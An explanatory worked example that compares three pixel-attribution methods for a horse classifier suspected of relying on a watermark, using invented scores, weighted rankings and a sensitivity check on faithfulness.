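Suppose a developer wants to know whether a horse classifier relies on a watermark, and compares three attribution methods on 500 photographs. Each method attributes the "horse" score to pixels, and all three pass the randomisation check. In the invented results below, each score runs from 0 to 1 on a scale fixed in advance, and higher is better.

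| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

No method is worse than another on all three scores, so the winner depends on the weights:

| Weights for faithfulness, stability and legibility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0.50 | 0.62 | **0.63** |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.58 | **0.61** | 0.56 |
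| 70%, 15%, 15% | **0.67** | 0.61 | 0.48 |

If stability and legibility get equal weight, C ranks first when faithfulness has less than 37.5% of the total weight, B ranks first from there to about 58%, and A ranks first above that. Publishing these thresholds lets readers with other priorities find their own answer.

A suits the developer's purpose best, because a legible heatmap is no use for finding a watermark if it highlights the wrong pixels, and a developer can tolerate some clutter. Setting a minimum faithfulness of 0.5 in advance would rule out C regardless of its other scores. B might be the better choice for a heatmap shown to the public.

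The developer then repeats the faithfulness test with different replacement values. If A's faithfulness falls to 0.65 and the other results stay the same, its total under the 70% weighting drops to 0.56, below B's 0.61. In that case, the developer should report that the choice between A and B depends on the replacement values, and test the watermark directly by editing it out of the photographs.
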